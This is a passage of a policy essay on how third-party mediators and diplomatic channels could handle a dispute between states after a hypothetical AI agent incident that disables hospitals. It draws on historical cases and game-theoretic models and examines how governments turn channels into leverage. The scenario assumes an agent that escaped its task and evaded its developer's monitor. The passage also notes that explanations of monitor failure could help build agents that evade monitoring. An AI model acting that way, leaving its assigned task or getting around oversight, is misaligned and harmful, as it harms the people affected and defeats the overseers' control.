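It is also hard to compare mediated crises with others, because mediators don't join crises at random. In his dissertation, *Politics by Means Other than War* (2006), Beardsley points out that Jimmy Carter's success at Camp David in 1978 followed five wars between Egypt and Israel and a visit to Jerusalem by Egypt's president, so peace was already within reach. Mediators in the Congo's war of 1998 to 2002, which involved seven states and several rebel groups, had a much harder task and failed repeatedly. After allowing for this selection, Beardsley finds that mediation helps, most of all when well-resourced mediators are willing to use every tactic and neither party is merely stalling. This is compatible with his later warning, since a mediator can bring about a peaceful settlement that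 fails years afterwards.

### Why A may not believe a peacemaker

Pressure works because the mediator has something to give or withhold. A mediator that can only talk has to be believed to have any influence. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, used a formal model to argue that a biased mediator can be more believable than a neutral one, though most people would expect the reverse.

In the terms of the hospital example, A is content with things as they are, with its developer paying nothing, while B may prefer retaliating to being left with the bill. The model then runs as follows:

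1. B learns how much a fight would cost it. A doesn't know.
2. C gets a hint, perhaps from its diplomats or intelligence service, about whether that cost is low enough for B to fight. The hint may be wrong.
3. C tells A what the hint was, or lies about it.
4. A offers B a share of what is in dispute.
5. B accepts the offer or fights.

Kydd illustrates this with numbers. A now holds 60 per cent of what is in dispute and would get 40 per cent on average from a fight, which would also cost it 30 per cent. B's cost lies anywhere between zero and 40 per cent, with every value equally likely, so there is an even chance that B would fight rather than accept the present situation. C's hint is right 60 per cent of the time. If A believes C, Kydd's formulas give these results:

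| C's hint | What C tells A | Share A keeps in its offer | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B probably won't fight | The truth | 50% | 20% |
| B probably won't fight | "B will fight" | 42% | 3% |
| B probably will fight | The truth | 42% | 5% |
| B probably will fight | "B won't fight" | 50% | 30% |

Whatever the hint, C makes a fight less likely by saying that B will fight, because A then makes a more generous offer. A mediator that only wants peace will therefore always give this warning. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning even when it is true.

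For A to believe C, C must have some reason to want A to keep a larger share. Let *b* be the weight C gives to A's share, where A's own weight is 1, and suppose that C minds a fight as much as A does. Then *b* must be above 0.78 for C to report honestly that B probably won't fight. If *b* is above 1.38, C cares so much about A's share that it will hide a real danger from A, which Kydd compares to being more royalist than the king. Both limits are proportional to how much C minds a fight, so they halve if C minds it half as much. In this example, C has to be something like a close ally of A, because mild sympathy would not be enough.

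An honest mediator does not always make a fight less likely. Without a mediator, A would keep 45 per cent and face a 12.5 per cent chance of a fight. With an honest one, the chance is 20 per cent half the time and 5 per cent the other half, which averages the same 12.5 per cent. Kydd's formulas show a reduction only in some situations, although he concludes that mediation reduces conflict. C is most useful to A when A would otherwise be too confident to concede anything. For example, if B's cost could be as high as 70 per cent, A on its own would offer nothing new and face a 29 per cent chance of a fight, which an honest mediator would cut to 21 per cent.

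The same reasoning applies to reassurance. At 07:00 C tells B's cabinet that the hospital attack was an accident. If C only wants to prevent a strike, it would say this even if the attack was deliberate, so B's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate should stay at 30 per cent. B has some reason to believe the same reassurance from its closest ally, which would have warned it about a deliberate attack. Because State C is friendly with both sides, it will find it hard to convince A that B is serious or B that A is innocent. Each side needs to hear this from a friend of its own.

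Kydd mentions a possible way out, in which a mediator sides with one party on one issue and with the other party on another. If C has AI developers and badly protected hospitals, it may share A's wish for low compensation and B's wish for the truth about the agent. A and B could then each trust C on the issue where it shares their interest.

### The replies, and the record

Kydd's two main cases fit the model well. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but it came from a government that sympathised with Britain. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milošević to take a NATO ground invasion seriously, and Serbia, which regarded Russia as a friend,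 accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges that Andrew Stigler disputes this account, arguing that Russia no longer shared Serbia's aims and that the invasion threat mattered little.

Two statistical studies that Kydd cites offer some support for the model. Patrick Regan found that conflicts lasted longer after neutral interventions than after biased ones. Christopher Gelpi examined mediation by state leaders in crises from 1918 to 1988 and found that a challenger did worse if the mediator was its ally, as we would expect if allies can persuade each other to make concessions. But Kydd admits that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have bribed or threatened their allies. Neither study included data on what mediators privately knew and said, so they don't test the part of the model about lying.

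Several replies accept the logic but look for other reasons for a mediator to be honest. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that a democratic government has more to lose by deceiving the parties, because its press is more likely to find out. Kydd's own later paper, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), departs from the earlier work and concludes that a mediator trying to build trust between two parties will fail if it is biased to either side or cares only about cooperation. The best candidate cares about the issue, prefers a middle outcome and isn't too afraid of conflict. So C's most useful bias depends on whether it has to deliver a warning that night or help A and B work together over the next year. A mediator's concern for its reputation also matters in the later model, and a state that mediates often has more to lose than one that mediates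 once.

Economists have also designed a mediator that gathers private messages from both sides and tells each what to do. It can make the parties more honest, but only by leaving some disputes unresolved when it already has enough information to settle them. Kydd objects that such a mediator is an automaton, since no diplomat would allow an avoidable war. A and B could give the job to a computer program that follows fixed rules, but it is hard to imagine their cabinets agreeing to that.

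Beardsley raises a more practical concern, that a mediator often can't learn anything the parties don't already know. This is probably less true of AI incidents. State A doesn't know whether state B will retaliate, and B doesn't know who sent the AI agent. An outsider with access to the logs could help answer the second question, whatever its feelings about either state.

### What the mediator gets out of it

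Mediators usually care about the terms of a settlement, as the political scientists Saadia Touval and William Zartman argued in the 1980s. When Henry Kissinger worked on a settlement after the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, he favoured returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt because he hoped to win Egypt as an ally and weaken Soviet influence, according to Kydd. Beardsley found the same pattern in the data: influential third parties were more likely to mediate, and to use the tactics that took the most resources, when they stood to gain enough.

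A mediator can benefit from its role even if it only carries messages. In 1970 and 1971 Pakistan carried secret messages between Washington and Beijing, which had no diplomatic relations, and in July 1971 it helped Henry Kissinger travel secretly to China. Pakistan's army was then killing civilians in what is now Bangladesh, and President Richard Nixon's administration said little about it, partly to protect the channel. Pakistan didn't have to propose terms or threaten anyone to get this restraint, because it was hard to replace as a messenger.

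Other mediators want status, access or business, and these motives affect how they mediate. A leader who hopes for a prize will prefer a ceremony this month to a sound technical report next year. A government that values its access to both capitals may be in no hurry to finish, because it could lose that access when the dispute ends. If C has AI companies of its own, it might suggest that B's hospitals buy their security software, or ask to see the developer's records because they would be useful to its own engineers. B shouldn't reject C for having such motives, since a state with nothing to gain might not answer a call at 04:00. But B should ask what C wants before telling C what terms it would accept.

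### Algeria and the hostages

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran held 52 of the Americans for 444 days. Washington froze Iranian assets and then broke off relations. Iranian leaders refused to negotiate directly, so from November 1980 Algerian diplomats carried proposals between the two governments. They also explained each side to the other. For example, they explained to Tehran that American law didn't let the president simply hand over the former Shah's fortune, which Tehran was more willing to hear from another revolutionary government than from Washington.

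Algeria resembled Kydd's friendly mediator. It had looked after Iran's interests in Washington since the break in relations, and its leaders had won their own war of independence, so Iran could not easily dismiss them as American agents. But Iran had other reasons to settle. Iraq had invaded in September 1980, Iran needed its money, and Ronald Reagan, who might have offered worse terms, was due to take office on 20 January 1981.

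As in the Iran Air settlement 15 years later, neither government would act first. The Algiers Accords of 19 January solved this with an escrow, in which a third party holds money until an agreed condition is met. The United States had nearly $8bn in Iranian assets moved to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had left Iran safely, the Bank of England released the funds. About $3.7bn repaid loans from American and other banks, $1.4bn stayed in escrow against disputed debts, and Iran received about $2.9bn. Algeria issued the declarations that set out the deal, and each government committed itself to them separately rather than signing a joint text.

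Thousands of American companies and citizens still had claims against Iran. The accords sent these to a new tribunal in The Hague. Each government chose three members, and those six chose three more or, if they couldn't agree, an outside authority did. A separate account of Iranian money, starting at $1bn, guaranteed payment to successful American claimants. The tribunal has closed nearly 4,000 cases, including the one over Iranian bank assets that became part of the Iran Air settlement. But Iran let the guarantee account fall below its agreed minimum in the 1990s.

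Algeria gained prestige, and may have hoped that Washington would become less friendly to Morocco, its rival over Western Sahara. If so, it was disappointed, since American arms sales to Morocco continued. The accords did not depend on Algeria's continued goodwill, because it had already certified that the hostages were out, the one task that only Algeria could do.

A similar escrow would suit the hospital dispute. The developer could deposit $10m with C's central bank, which would release it to the hospitals when B lifted its sanctions on the company. The Algerian condition, that an aircraft with 52 people on board had left Tehran, was easy to check. "The agent is fully contained" would be a much worse condition, because C would have to rely on somebody else's assurance.

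### A ceasefire with two histories

On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire for four days. On 10 May Donald Trump announced a full ceasefire after what he called a long night of talks mediated by the United States.

India gave a different account. Its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said that Pakistan's director general of military operations had called his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time, and that they had agreed to stop firing at 17:00. The holders of these two posts have had a hotline for decades. In June, according to Misri, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told Trump that the ceasefire had been arranged through military channels at Pakistan's request, without mediation. India also says that trade never came up,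 though Trump has said repeatedly that he used it as a threat.

Pakistan thanked Trump and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, later said the ceasefire offer had reached him through Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. When Dar asked Rubio in July what had happened to the promised talks at a neutral site, Rubio replied that India considered the matter bilateral.

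Most of these accounts can be true together. American officials certainly phoned both governments and carried messages, which is facilitation. The officers then settled the time of the ceasefire on their own line. The main disagreement is over whether Washington also used pressure, and outsiders can't resolve it without the records of the calls. All three governments had reasons for the version they chose. India has insisted since 1972 that it and Pakistan should settle their disputes without outsiders. Pakistan wants foreign involvement in Kashmir, and Trump wanted credit for the ceasefire.

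The military hotline was useful partly because it let India agree to stop without accepting a mediator. A and B may need the same option. If C has persuaded A to send a notification, A can send it on the ordinary line and B can answer without admitting that C was involved. They should also agree beforehand on who may announce a result, because a mediator who claims credit too early can make the deal harder to accept at home.

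### Who could mediate an AI dispute

No third party has publicly mediated between two governments over an AI incident, so the table is based on what the candidate mediators have done elsewhere and how they depend on the countries with large AI developers.

| Candidate | Trust | Technical skill | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Secretary-General | Represents no single state, but Washington rejects a large UN role in AI | Few engineers of his own; can consult the UN's scientific panel | Permanent members can veto an appointment and withhold money |
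| Switzerland | Long experience of representing states that don't speak to each other; less welcome in Moscow since it joined EU sanctions in 2022 | Strong universities | Relies on European and American markets |
| Singapore | Works with both Washington and Beijing, and hosted Trump's first meeting with Kim Jong Un | Has its own AI safety institute | Depends on trade with China and security ties with the United States |
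| Gulf states | Much practice with hostages, prisoner exchanges and ceasefires | Large computing projects, fewer independent testers | Need American chips and protection |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China | May appeal to developing countries; hard for Washington to accept | No record | China as founder and likely host |
| AI safety and security institutes | Other governments may see them as arms of their own state | High | Their ministries, and developers who grant access |
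| Independent evaluators | Belong to no government, but developers often invite them | High | Need developers' access, and have little protection from lawsuits |

The Secretary-General can act even against a powerful state if that state agrees. In 1985 French agents sank a Greenpeace ship, the Rainbow Warrior, in a New Zealand harbour and killed a photographer. France and New Zealand asked Javier Pérez de Cuéllar for a binding ruling, and in 1986 he told France to apologise and pay $7m. He also told it not to oppose imports of New Zealand butter into the European Community, so even this settlement involved trade. The US government would likewise have to consent in a dispute over an American developer's AI agent. A new Secretary-General is due to take office in January 2027 and will first have to build a relationship with Washington.

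Switzerland and Singapore are better placed for the first night of an incident, because both have diplomats whom either side could call without making a political statement. But they are small, which exposes them to economic pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods, and cut it to 15 per cent only after a deal that November. The tariff had nothing to do with mediation, but a Swiss diplomat would have it in mind when giving Washington unwelcome news.

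Gulf governments have recent experience as mediators, and Qatar has also come under pressure for mediating. They also have a financial interest in AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. If either company's agent had disabled the hospitals, a mediator from the investing country would have money at stake in the finding. By Kydd's argument, that stake is less of a problem than it seems when the mediator has to tell the developer's home government that B is serious, but it rules the mediator out for convincing B that the incident was an accident.

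The World AI Cooperation Organization might be able to help two developing countries whose dispute involves neither American nor Chinese systems. It would be a poor mediator in a dispute with China. Beijing has also founded the International Organization for Mediation, which opened in Hong Kong in October 2025, so the AI body may never need to mediate.

National institutes and independent evaluators are unlikely to settle who pays. An institute's engineers can't make promises for their government, and an evaluator has no aid to offer and no foreign ministry to call. But they can read a log and tell what the agent did, which none of the diplomats in the table can do without help.

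### Keeping the engineers out of the bargaining

State C may be tempted to offer both services, with its diplomats talking to the two cabinets while its engineers examine the developer's records. B should be wary of this, because a mediator wants a deal, and an ambiguous finding often makes a deal easier to reach than a clear one does. If the same officials are responsible for both, B can't tell whether they concluded "probably an accident" because the records support it or because it helps the negotiations.

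The two tasks also need different kinds of trust. B has to rely on C's word that A is willing to pay, because nobody can check a private conversation. B can check a fact-finder's conclusions if the fact-finder shows how each one follows from log entries, and B can compare those entries with its own records and the fingerprints stored abroad. A biased fact-finder is therefore less dangerous than a biased mediator if B's experts can see enough of the evidence. If A insists on secrecy, the fact-finder's independence matters much more, and a panel with a member from each side is safer than a single institute.

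Separate teams also make it easier for the developer's engineers to admit mistakes, as long as C's diplomats don't hear an admission before the report is published and use it to press A for a higher payment.

In the hospital example, C could start at 04:00 by asking A's government to wake the right people and telling B when it has done so. C should tell B that A calls the incident an accident, without vouching for that claim. Before the cabinet meets, C could propose that B hold off for 72 hours while A preserves the logs and lets a technical team in. The team should report to A and B at the same time, and to C no earlier. C's diplomats could then bargain over money, expressions of regret and sanctions for as long as it takes, and its central bank could hold the payment.

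C should also say at the start what it expects in return. It may want only public thanks. But if it hopes for cheaper chips from A or a naval base in B, both governments are better off knowing this at 04:00 than at 07:45, when C is carrying the only message that could stop a strike.

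## How a channel is turned into leverage

The parties to a dispute can bargain with a mediator that openly wants something in return, such as a naval base. Pressure is harder to deal with when a government applies it through what looks like normal use of the channel, such as postponing a meeting, filing a complaint, objecting to a candidate or asking one more technical question. Governments also do these things for honest reasons, and a single case rarely shows whether pressure was the aim. Most documented cases come from military, trade and hostage diplomacy, so they are good evidence of what governments are willing to do to a channel but weaker evidence of what they could gain by doing it to an AI channel.

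### Cancelled talks and refused calls

The simplest tactic is to stop using the channel, either by announcing a suspension or by not answering calls. This works best when the other side needs the channel more.

On 5 August 2022 China cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States: calls between regional commanders, defence policy talks, and meetings under a 1998 agreement on making encounters at sea and in the air safer. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs and several kinds of police work. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was responding to a visit to Taiwan that week by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, despite China's strong opposition. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and said the visit broke American commitments. The White House called the cancellations irresponsible because Chinese forces were firing missiles around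 Taiwan and the risk of a mistake was high. Its spokesman added that senior military leaders on both sides could still reach each other.

The maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, 20 months later, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Washington had not changed its policy on Taiwan. With the drug talks, however, China obtained a concession on another subject by restoring cooperation. Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks at a summit in California in November 2023, and the next day the United States lifted export restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. Washington had imposed the restrictions in 2020 over alleged abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing had named them as an obstacle to cooperation on drugs. Military talks restarted after the same summit without any comparable public concession.

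China also refused a call during a crisis. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers. The Pentagon later complained that such lines matter most during crises. China's defence ministry replied that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking because it had used force against a civilian airship. China maintained that the balloon had drifted off course by accident, while the United States maintained that it was there to spy. By refusing the call, China gave up a chance to argue its case in private.

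Similarly, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Anger explains these silences at least as well as calculation does. So does slow decision-making in a government whose officials need approval from above before they talk to foreigners, and the side that is waiting cannot tell which of the three is the cause.

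In an AI incident, A probably wouldn't announce a suspension. The agreement between Washington and Beijing has no public deadline for replies. Under such terms, A's contact point could say at 05:00 and again at 07:00 that it was still investigating. A could also suspend selectively, as Russia did with its nuclear notifications in 2023. It might keep sending warnings, which benefit its own reputation, but stop answering questions.

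### North Korea's telephone lines

North Korea has cut its communication lines to South Korea often enough to compare the results. It cut them in February 2016, after Seoul closed a jointly run industrial park, and restored them in January 2018, just before the Winter Olympics in the South. It cut them again on 9 June 2020, saying that leaflets defectors were sending across the border by balloon insulted its leader. A week later it blew up the two countries' liaison office.

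Within hours of the North's first complaint, before the lines went dead, Seoul had promised to prepare a ban on the leaflets. Parliament passed the ban in December 2020, and the constitutional court struck it down in 2023. The lines stayed closed until July 2021, then worked for about two weeks until North Korea stopped answering in protest at military exercises by South Korea and the United States. It answered again from October 2021 to April 2023, and South Korean officials were still making unanswered calls in 2025.

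The pressure of 2020 produced a law, although South Korea's government wanted better relations anyway and may have disliked the leaflets for its own reasons. The later cuts brought no visible concession, probably in part because South Korea had learned to manage without the lines. A separate telephone at the border, which connects the North Korean army to the American-led United Nations Command, also helped somewhat.

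A state could do the same with an AI line, switching it off before every negotiation. The Korean experience suggests that this would work once or twice before the other side made other arrangements.

### What a suspension is worth

The expected cost of losing a channel for a while is roughly

(1 − *r*) × *q* × *T* × *L*.

Here *L* is the loss the channel would avert in an incident, *q* is the chance of an incident in a year, *T* is the length of the suspension in years, and *r* is the share of the channel's value that backup routes preserve. As an invented example, suppose that *q* is 0.2, the suspension lasts six months, and there is no backup. The channel would avert a loss of $50bn for B, whose hospitals and power companies are badly protected, and $10bn for A. The expected cost of the suspension is then 0.2 × 0.5 × $50bn = $5bn for B and $1bn for A. There is a 90% chance that no incident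 would happen in those six months and neither side would lose anything, which is partly why governments find it easy to suspend a channel.

| Situation | Cost to B | Cost to A |
|---|---|---|
| Six months without the channel, no backup | $5bn | $1bn |
| Twenty months, as with the maritime talks | $16.7bn | $3.3bn |
| Six months, with backups that preserve 80 per cent of the value | $1bn | $0.2bn |
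| No channel during an incident already under way | $50bn | $10bn |

If B believes that A will suspend the channel for six months, it should be willing to give up anything it values at less than $5bn to prevent this. But once B has refused, carrying out the threat costs A $1bn and has no guaranteed benefit. The threat is therefore believable only if A expects to gain more than $1bn from it. For example, voters at home may applaud, B may give in after a month or two, or other countries may take A's next threat more seriously. The threat would also be believable if A had almost nothing to lose, for instance because B had no developers whose agents could reach A.

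The last row applies at 03:00 in the hospital example. The incident has happened, so its probability and the length of the suspension no longer matter, and the channel is worth ten times as much to B as it was the day before. A gains less leverage than this increase suggests, because it would also lose ten times as much by staying silent, mainly because a cabinet that hears nothing from A is more likely to order a strike. A threat to stay silent that night is therefore hard to believe if B can hurt the state making it, and much easier to believe if B can't.

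With the backup routes in the third row, A can extract $1bn instead of $5bn. The routes also reduce A's own losses from a suspension, so A might suspend the channel more often. B would still be better off, because each suspension would do it less harm.

The weakest part of this calculation is *L*, because no AI channel has averted a measured loss. A and B would also estimate every value differently, and a cabinet that thinks incidents are very unlikely will give the threat little weight. The length of the suspension is uncertain too. In August 2022, nobody outside the Chinese leadership could know whether the talks would be suspended for two months or twenty, and the leadership may not have known either.

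### Suspension as protest

Canceling talks lets a government show how seriously it takes a grievance without breaking the law or directly harming anyone. If states had to keep every channel open, they would have few options between a diplomatic note and a show of force. Western governments also suspend contacts in response to disputes. The United States postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing the day before it shot down a Chinese balloon. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, but kept political and military contacts open.

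Chinese strategists also argue that safety arrangements mostly benefit the United States. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, while Chinese ones seldom come near California, so rules that make these encounters safer mostly make it safer for Americans to keep coming. A similar argument could apply to AI. If most runaway agents came from American companies, a channel that helped settle each incident would reduce the pressure on Washington to supervise them.

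This objection is reasonable against an annual meeting at which one side apologises and changes nothing, but much less persuasive against a message listing the addresses a hospital should block, because that message helps the patients more than it helps the developer.

The word "protest" also covers more than one kind of act. A government that skips a meeting because of an insult may not be asking for anything, while one that offers to resume when the other side lifts a sanction is using the channel as leverage. The first can turn into the second, as it did with the drug talks. Which activity a government suspends probably matters more than what it calls the suspension. American officers in Moscow in 1980 protested over Afghanistan by refusing the customary outings, but they still reviewed the incidents at sea. Refusing an emergency call in protest could get people killed.

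### Complaints and empty chairs

A formal procedure can give an accusation more standing than a press conference. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories, and it called a meeting of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, who discussed the claim in Geneva that September. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories studied diseases to protect public health, and the parties could not agree on a conclusion.

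In October Russia became the first state to use Article VI of the convention, which allows a party to complain to the Security Council. It submitted a file of more than 300 pages and a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of Council members to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the draft. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

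Russia did not get the investigation it wanted, but diplomats had to discuss its accusation for several months while its army fought in Ukraine. The UN's disarmament office said it knew of no biological weapons programme there, but that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. This helped Russia, because the office could not rule out the accusation without investigating it.

At first sight, B's honest complaint about its hospitals would look much like an abusive one. A could exploit this by sending B a dozen notifications claiming that B's agents had broken into A's networks. B's engineers would have to check them all the same night, and other countries would see two governments making similar accusations. Since a language model can write a 300-page file in minutes, the length of a complaint will be a poor guide to the effort behind it.

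A state that doesn't want to explain itself can ignore the channel. Under the Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other has 48 hours to reply. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia about the troops near its border, and Russia did not answer. Ukraine then called a meeting for 15 February, which Russia did not attend. In public, Russian officials denied planning an invasion and said that Russia could move troops on its own territory as it liked. The invasion began on 24 February.

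Ukraine's request could not stop an invasion, but Russia's failure to attend the meeting gave other governments one more reason to believe the warnings. To avoid raising similar suspicion, a government might attend a meeting on an AI incident but send a diplomat who has never seen the developer's logs. The diplomat could promise to pass on every question, and B would learn about as little as Ukraine did.

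### Appointments that one state can block

The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. Governments appoint them by consensus, so any one government can block an appointment. The United States blocked every appointment from 2017, and by December 2019 only one member remained. A country that loses a case can now appeal to a body that cannot hear it, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this the same month in a steel dispute with India. Indonesia did it in December 2022, after losing to the European Union over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

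American administrations of both parties have given similar reasons for blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. They complain that it missed its 90-day deadline, treated its own earlier decisions as precedents and invented obligations that members had never accepted. Some other governments agree with parts of this. The blockade has failed for years to bring about reforms, but it immediately allowed the United States to avoid unwelcome rulings, so the United States has little reason to end it.

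An inquiry into an AI incident would offer the same opportunity. Suppose B proposes an inquiry like the Dogger Bank commission, with three outside members. A could accept at 07:30, when B's ministers badly need something to announce, and then spend a year rejecting every outsider B suggests. It could object, perhaps fairly each time, that one has worked for a competitor of the developer and that another has no security clearance. At an international hub that works by consensus, a member could block the appointment of the chief engineer. It could even more easily leave its own contact point without a qualified deputy, since that needs no vote.

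### Talking to gain time or standing

Some governments agree to talks that they do not want to succeed, because they can benefit from meeting even if nothing is settled. Oliver Richmond argued in *Devious Objectives and the Disputants' View of International Mediation* (1998) that parties may accept mediation to gain time, find allies, attract international attention or win recognition. In Cyprus, which has had peace talks on and off since 1968, Turkish Cypriot leaders long wanted to sit at the table as political equals, while Greek Cypriot leaders wanted the talks to confirm that theirs was the island's only legitimate government.

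Peace talks in Colombia bought time for both sides. In late 1998 President Andrés Pastrana withdrew the army from an area about the size of Switzerland to begin negotiations with the FARC guerrillas. The guerrillas used the area to recruit, hide hostages and profit from the drug trade. Pastrana's government used the same three years to rebuild its army with American money. He ended the talks in February 2002, after guerrillas hijacked an airliner. In the long run the army gained more from the delay than the guerrillas did.

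A developer's records may disappear during negotiations. A could agree to negotiate, ask for a new translation of B's claim, and let the company delete the logs on its usual schedule. The company might also replace the model, so that investigators could no longer run the version that escaped. Standing would matter most to governments whose status other countries dispute. Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced chips but is not a member of the UN, and Beijing would object if a UN hub listed a contact point for it as a separate country. The hub might have to choose between leaving Taiwan out of its network and arguing with Beijing over how to list it.

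B should not refuse talks just because A may be stalling. Even insincere talks are useful on the first morning if they postpone a strike until the logs arrive. They become a bad deal for B later, when B has accepted a delay and A has given up nothing else.

### Pressure on the messenger

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Qatar carried messages between Israel and Hamas and helped arrange a week-long truce that November. Some of Hamas's political leaders lived in Doha, so American and Israeli politicians demanded that Qatar pressure them. In April 2024 Steny Hoyer, a senior Democrat in Congress, said the United States should reconsider its relationship with Qatar if it did not apply that pressure. Two days later the Qatari prime minister said Qatar was reassessing its role as a mediator, and gave as the reason that politicians were misusing its mediation for narrow interests.

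In November 2024 Qatar paused its mediation between Israel and Hamas. Its foreign ministry said Qatar would not let mediation become a reason to blackmail it, and accused the parties of using the negotiations to justify continuing the war. American officials told reporters that they had asked Qatar to expel the Hamas leaders. Qatar later resumed mediating, and Israel and Hamas agreed on a ceasefire in January 2025.

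Hoyer's demand had some basis, since a mediator that houses one party's leaders has some influence over them. But Qatar could host and talk to Hamas only as long as Hamas found the relationship useful, and harder pressure might have ended it. Qatar's pause also put pressure on the others, because they all needed its mediation. It is impossible to say how much the pause contributed to the ceasefire, because the war and American politics changed a great deal in those two months.

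A mediator in an AI dispute could be pressured through its access to computing power. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, countries it considers likely routes for diverting chips to China. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that qualifying shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt. The rule exposes Singapore to the kind of pressure that the 2025 tariff put on Switzerland, though there is no sign that it is connected to mediation.

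A party can also send threats through the mediator. A might ask C to mention to B that some ministers in A are losing patience with the arrangement. If B protests, A can say that C misunderstood.

### Questions that collect secrets

After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq accused its inspectors of spying. The inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and no UN weapons inspectors returned for almost four years. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to listen to Iraqi military communications. Officials defended some of this eavesdropping as help for the inspectors, whom Iraq was deceiving, but it gave Iraq a true example to support its complaints. The Security Council replaced the commission a year after the inspectors left.

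An AI channel would make this temptation stronger, because the same question may serve both defense and spying. B needs to know why the developer's monitor failed to notice the agent leaving its task. A full answer would help B's hospitals defend themselves, but it would also help B's intelligence service build another agent that the monitor would miss. B could also report an intrusion that never happened, to see how quickly A can find a developer and which records it keeps.

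Suspicion of this kind already surrounds the talks between Washington and Beijing. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. China called the accusation groundless, The Straits Times reports. Distillation requires access to a model and a great many questions, so a company doesn't need a diplomatic channel for it. Nobody has published evidence that either government used the AI talks to collect secrets, but the accusation may still make American developers reluctant to explain their failures to Chinese officials.

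### Chips, trade and the line to Beijing

Washington and Beijing often make progress on one economic subject depend on another. In November China said it was open to buying more American farm products if both sides carried out an agreement to cut tariffs on about $30bn of imports each, according to ABC Color's *China y EEUU celebran en Pekín la primera reunión de su grupo* (2026). In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for American chip controls. Beijing has now suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, a little over two weeks after the current trade truce expires, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

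The AI talks are part of the US-China trade talks. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Scott Bessent and He Lifeng led it. The Commerce Department said it had issued the November chip rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Politico reported that Bessent himself had pushed the rule through, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Bessent, who wants prompt warnings from Beijing, is therefore also responsible for a rule that Beijing wants him to withdraw. This makes it easy to tie the warnings to the rule, but it doesn't show that anyone has tried to.

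The closest thing to explicit linkage is a statement by China's commerce ministry on 20 October. The United States had ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and had sanctioned Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. The ministry demanded that the United States withdraw the measures against Chinese companies and, in the same sentence, hoped it would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry did not threaten to suspend anything. The plainer reading is that China wanted to discuss its complaint in the dialogue, though an American official could take the statement as a hint that the dialogue depends on better treatment.

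The chip rule gave Beijing a stronger reason to do so. Besides the licences for five countries, it gives foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain American approval. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry mentioned the AI channel in its reported remarks. Three days after the rule came out, Xi asked Trump for closer communication on AI risks. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports that Chinese and American officers also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for the maritime safety talks. China cancelled these talks in 2022 and could have done so again, but did not. That is some evidence against linkage, though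 Beijing may care less about chips than about Taiwan.

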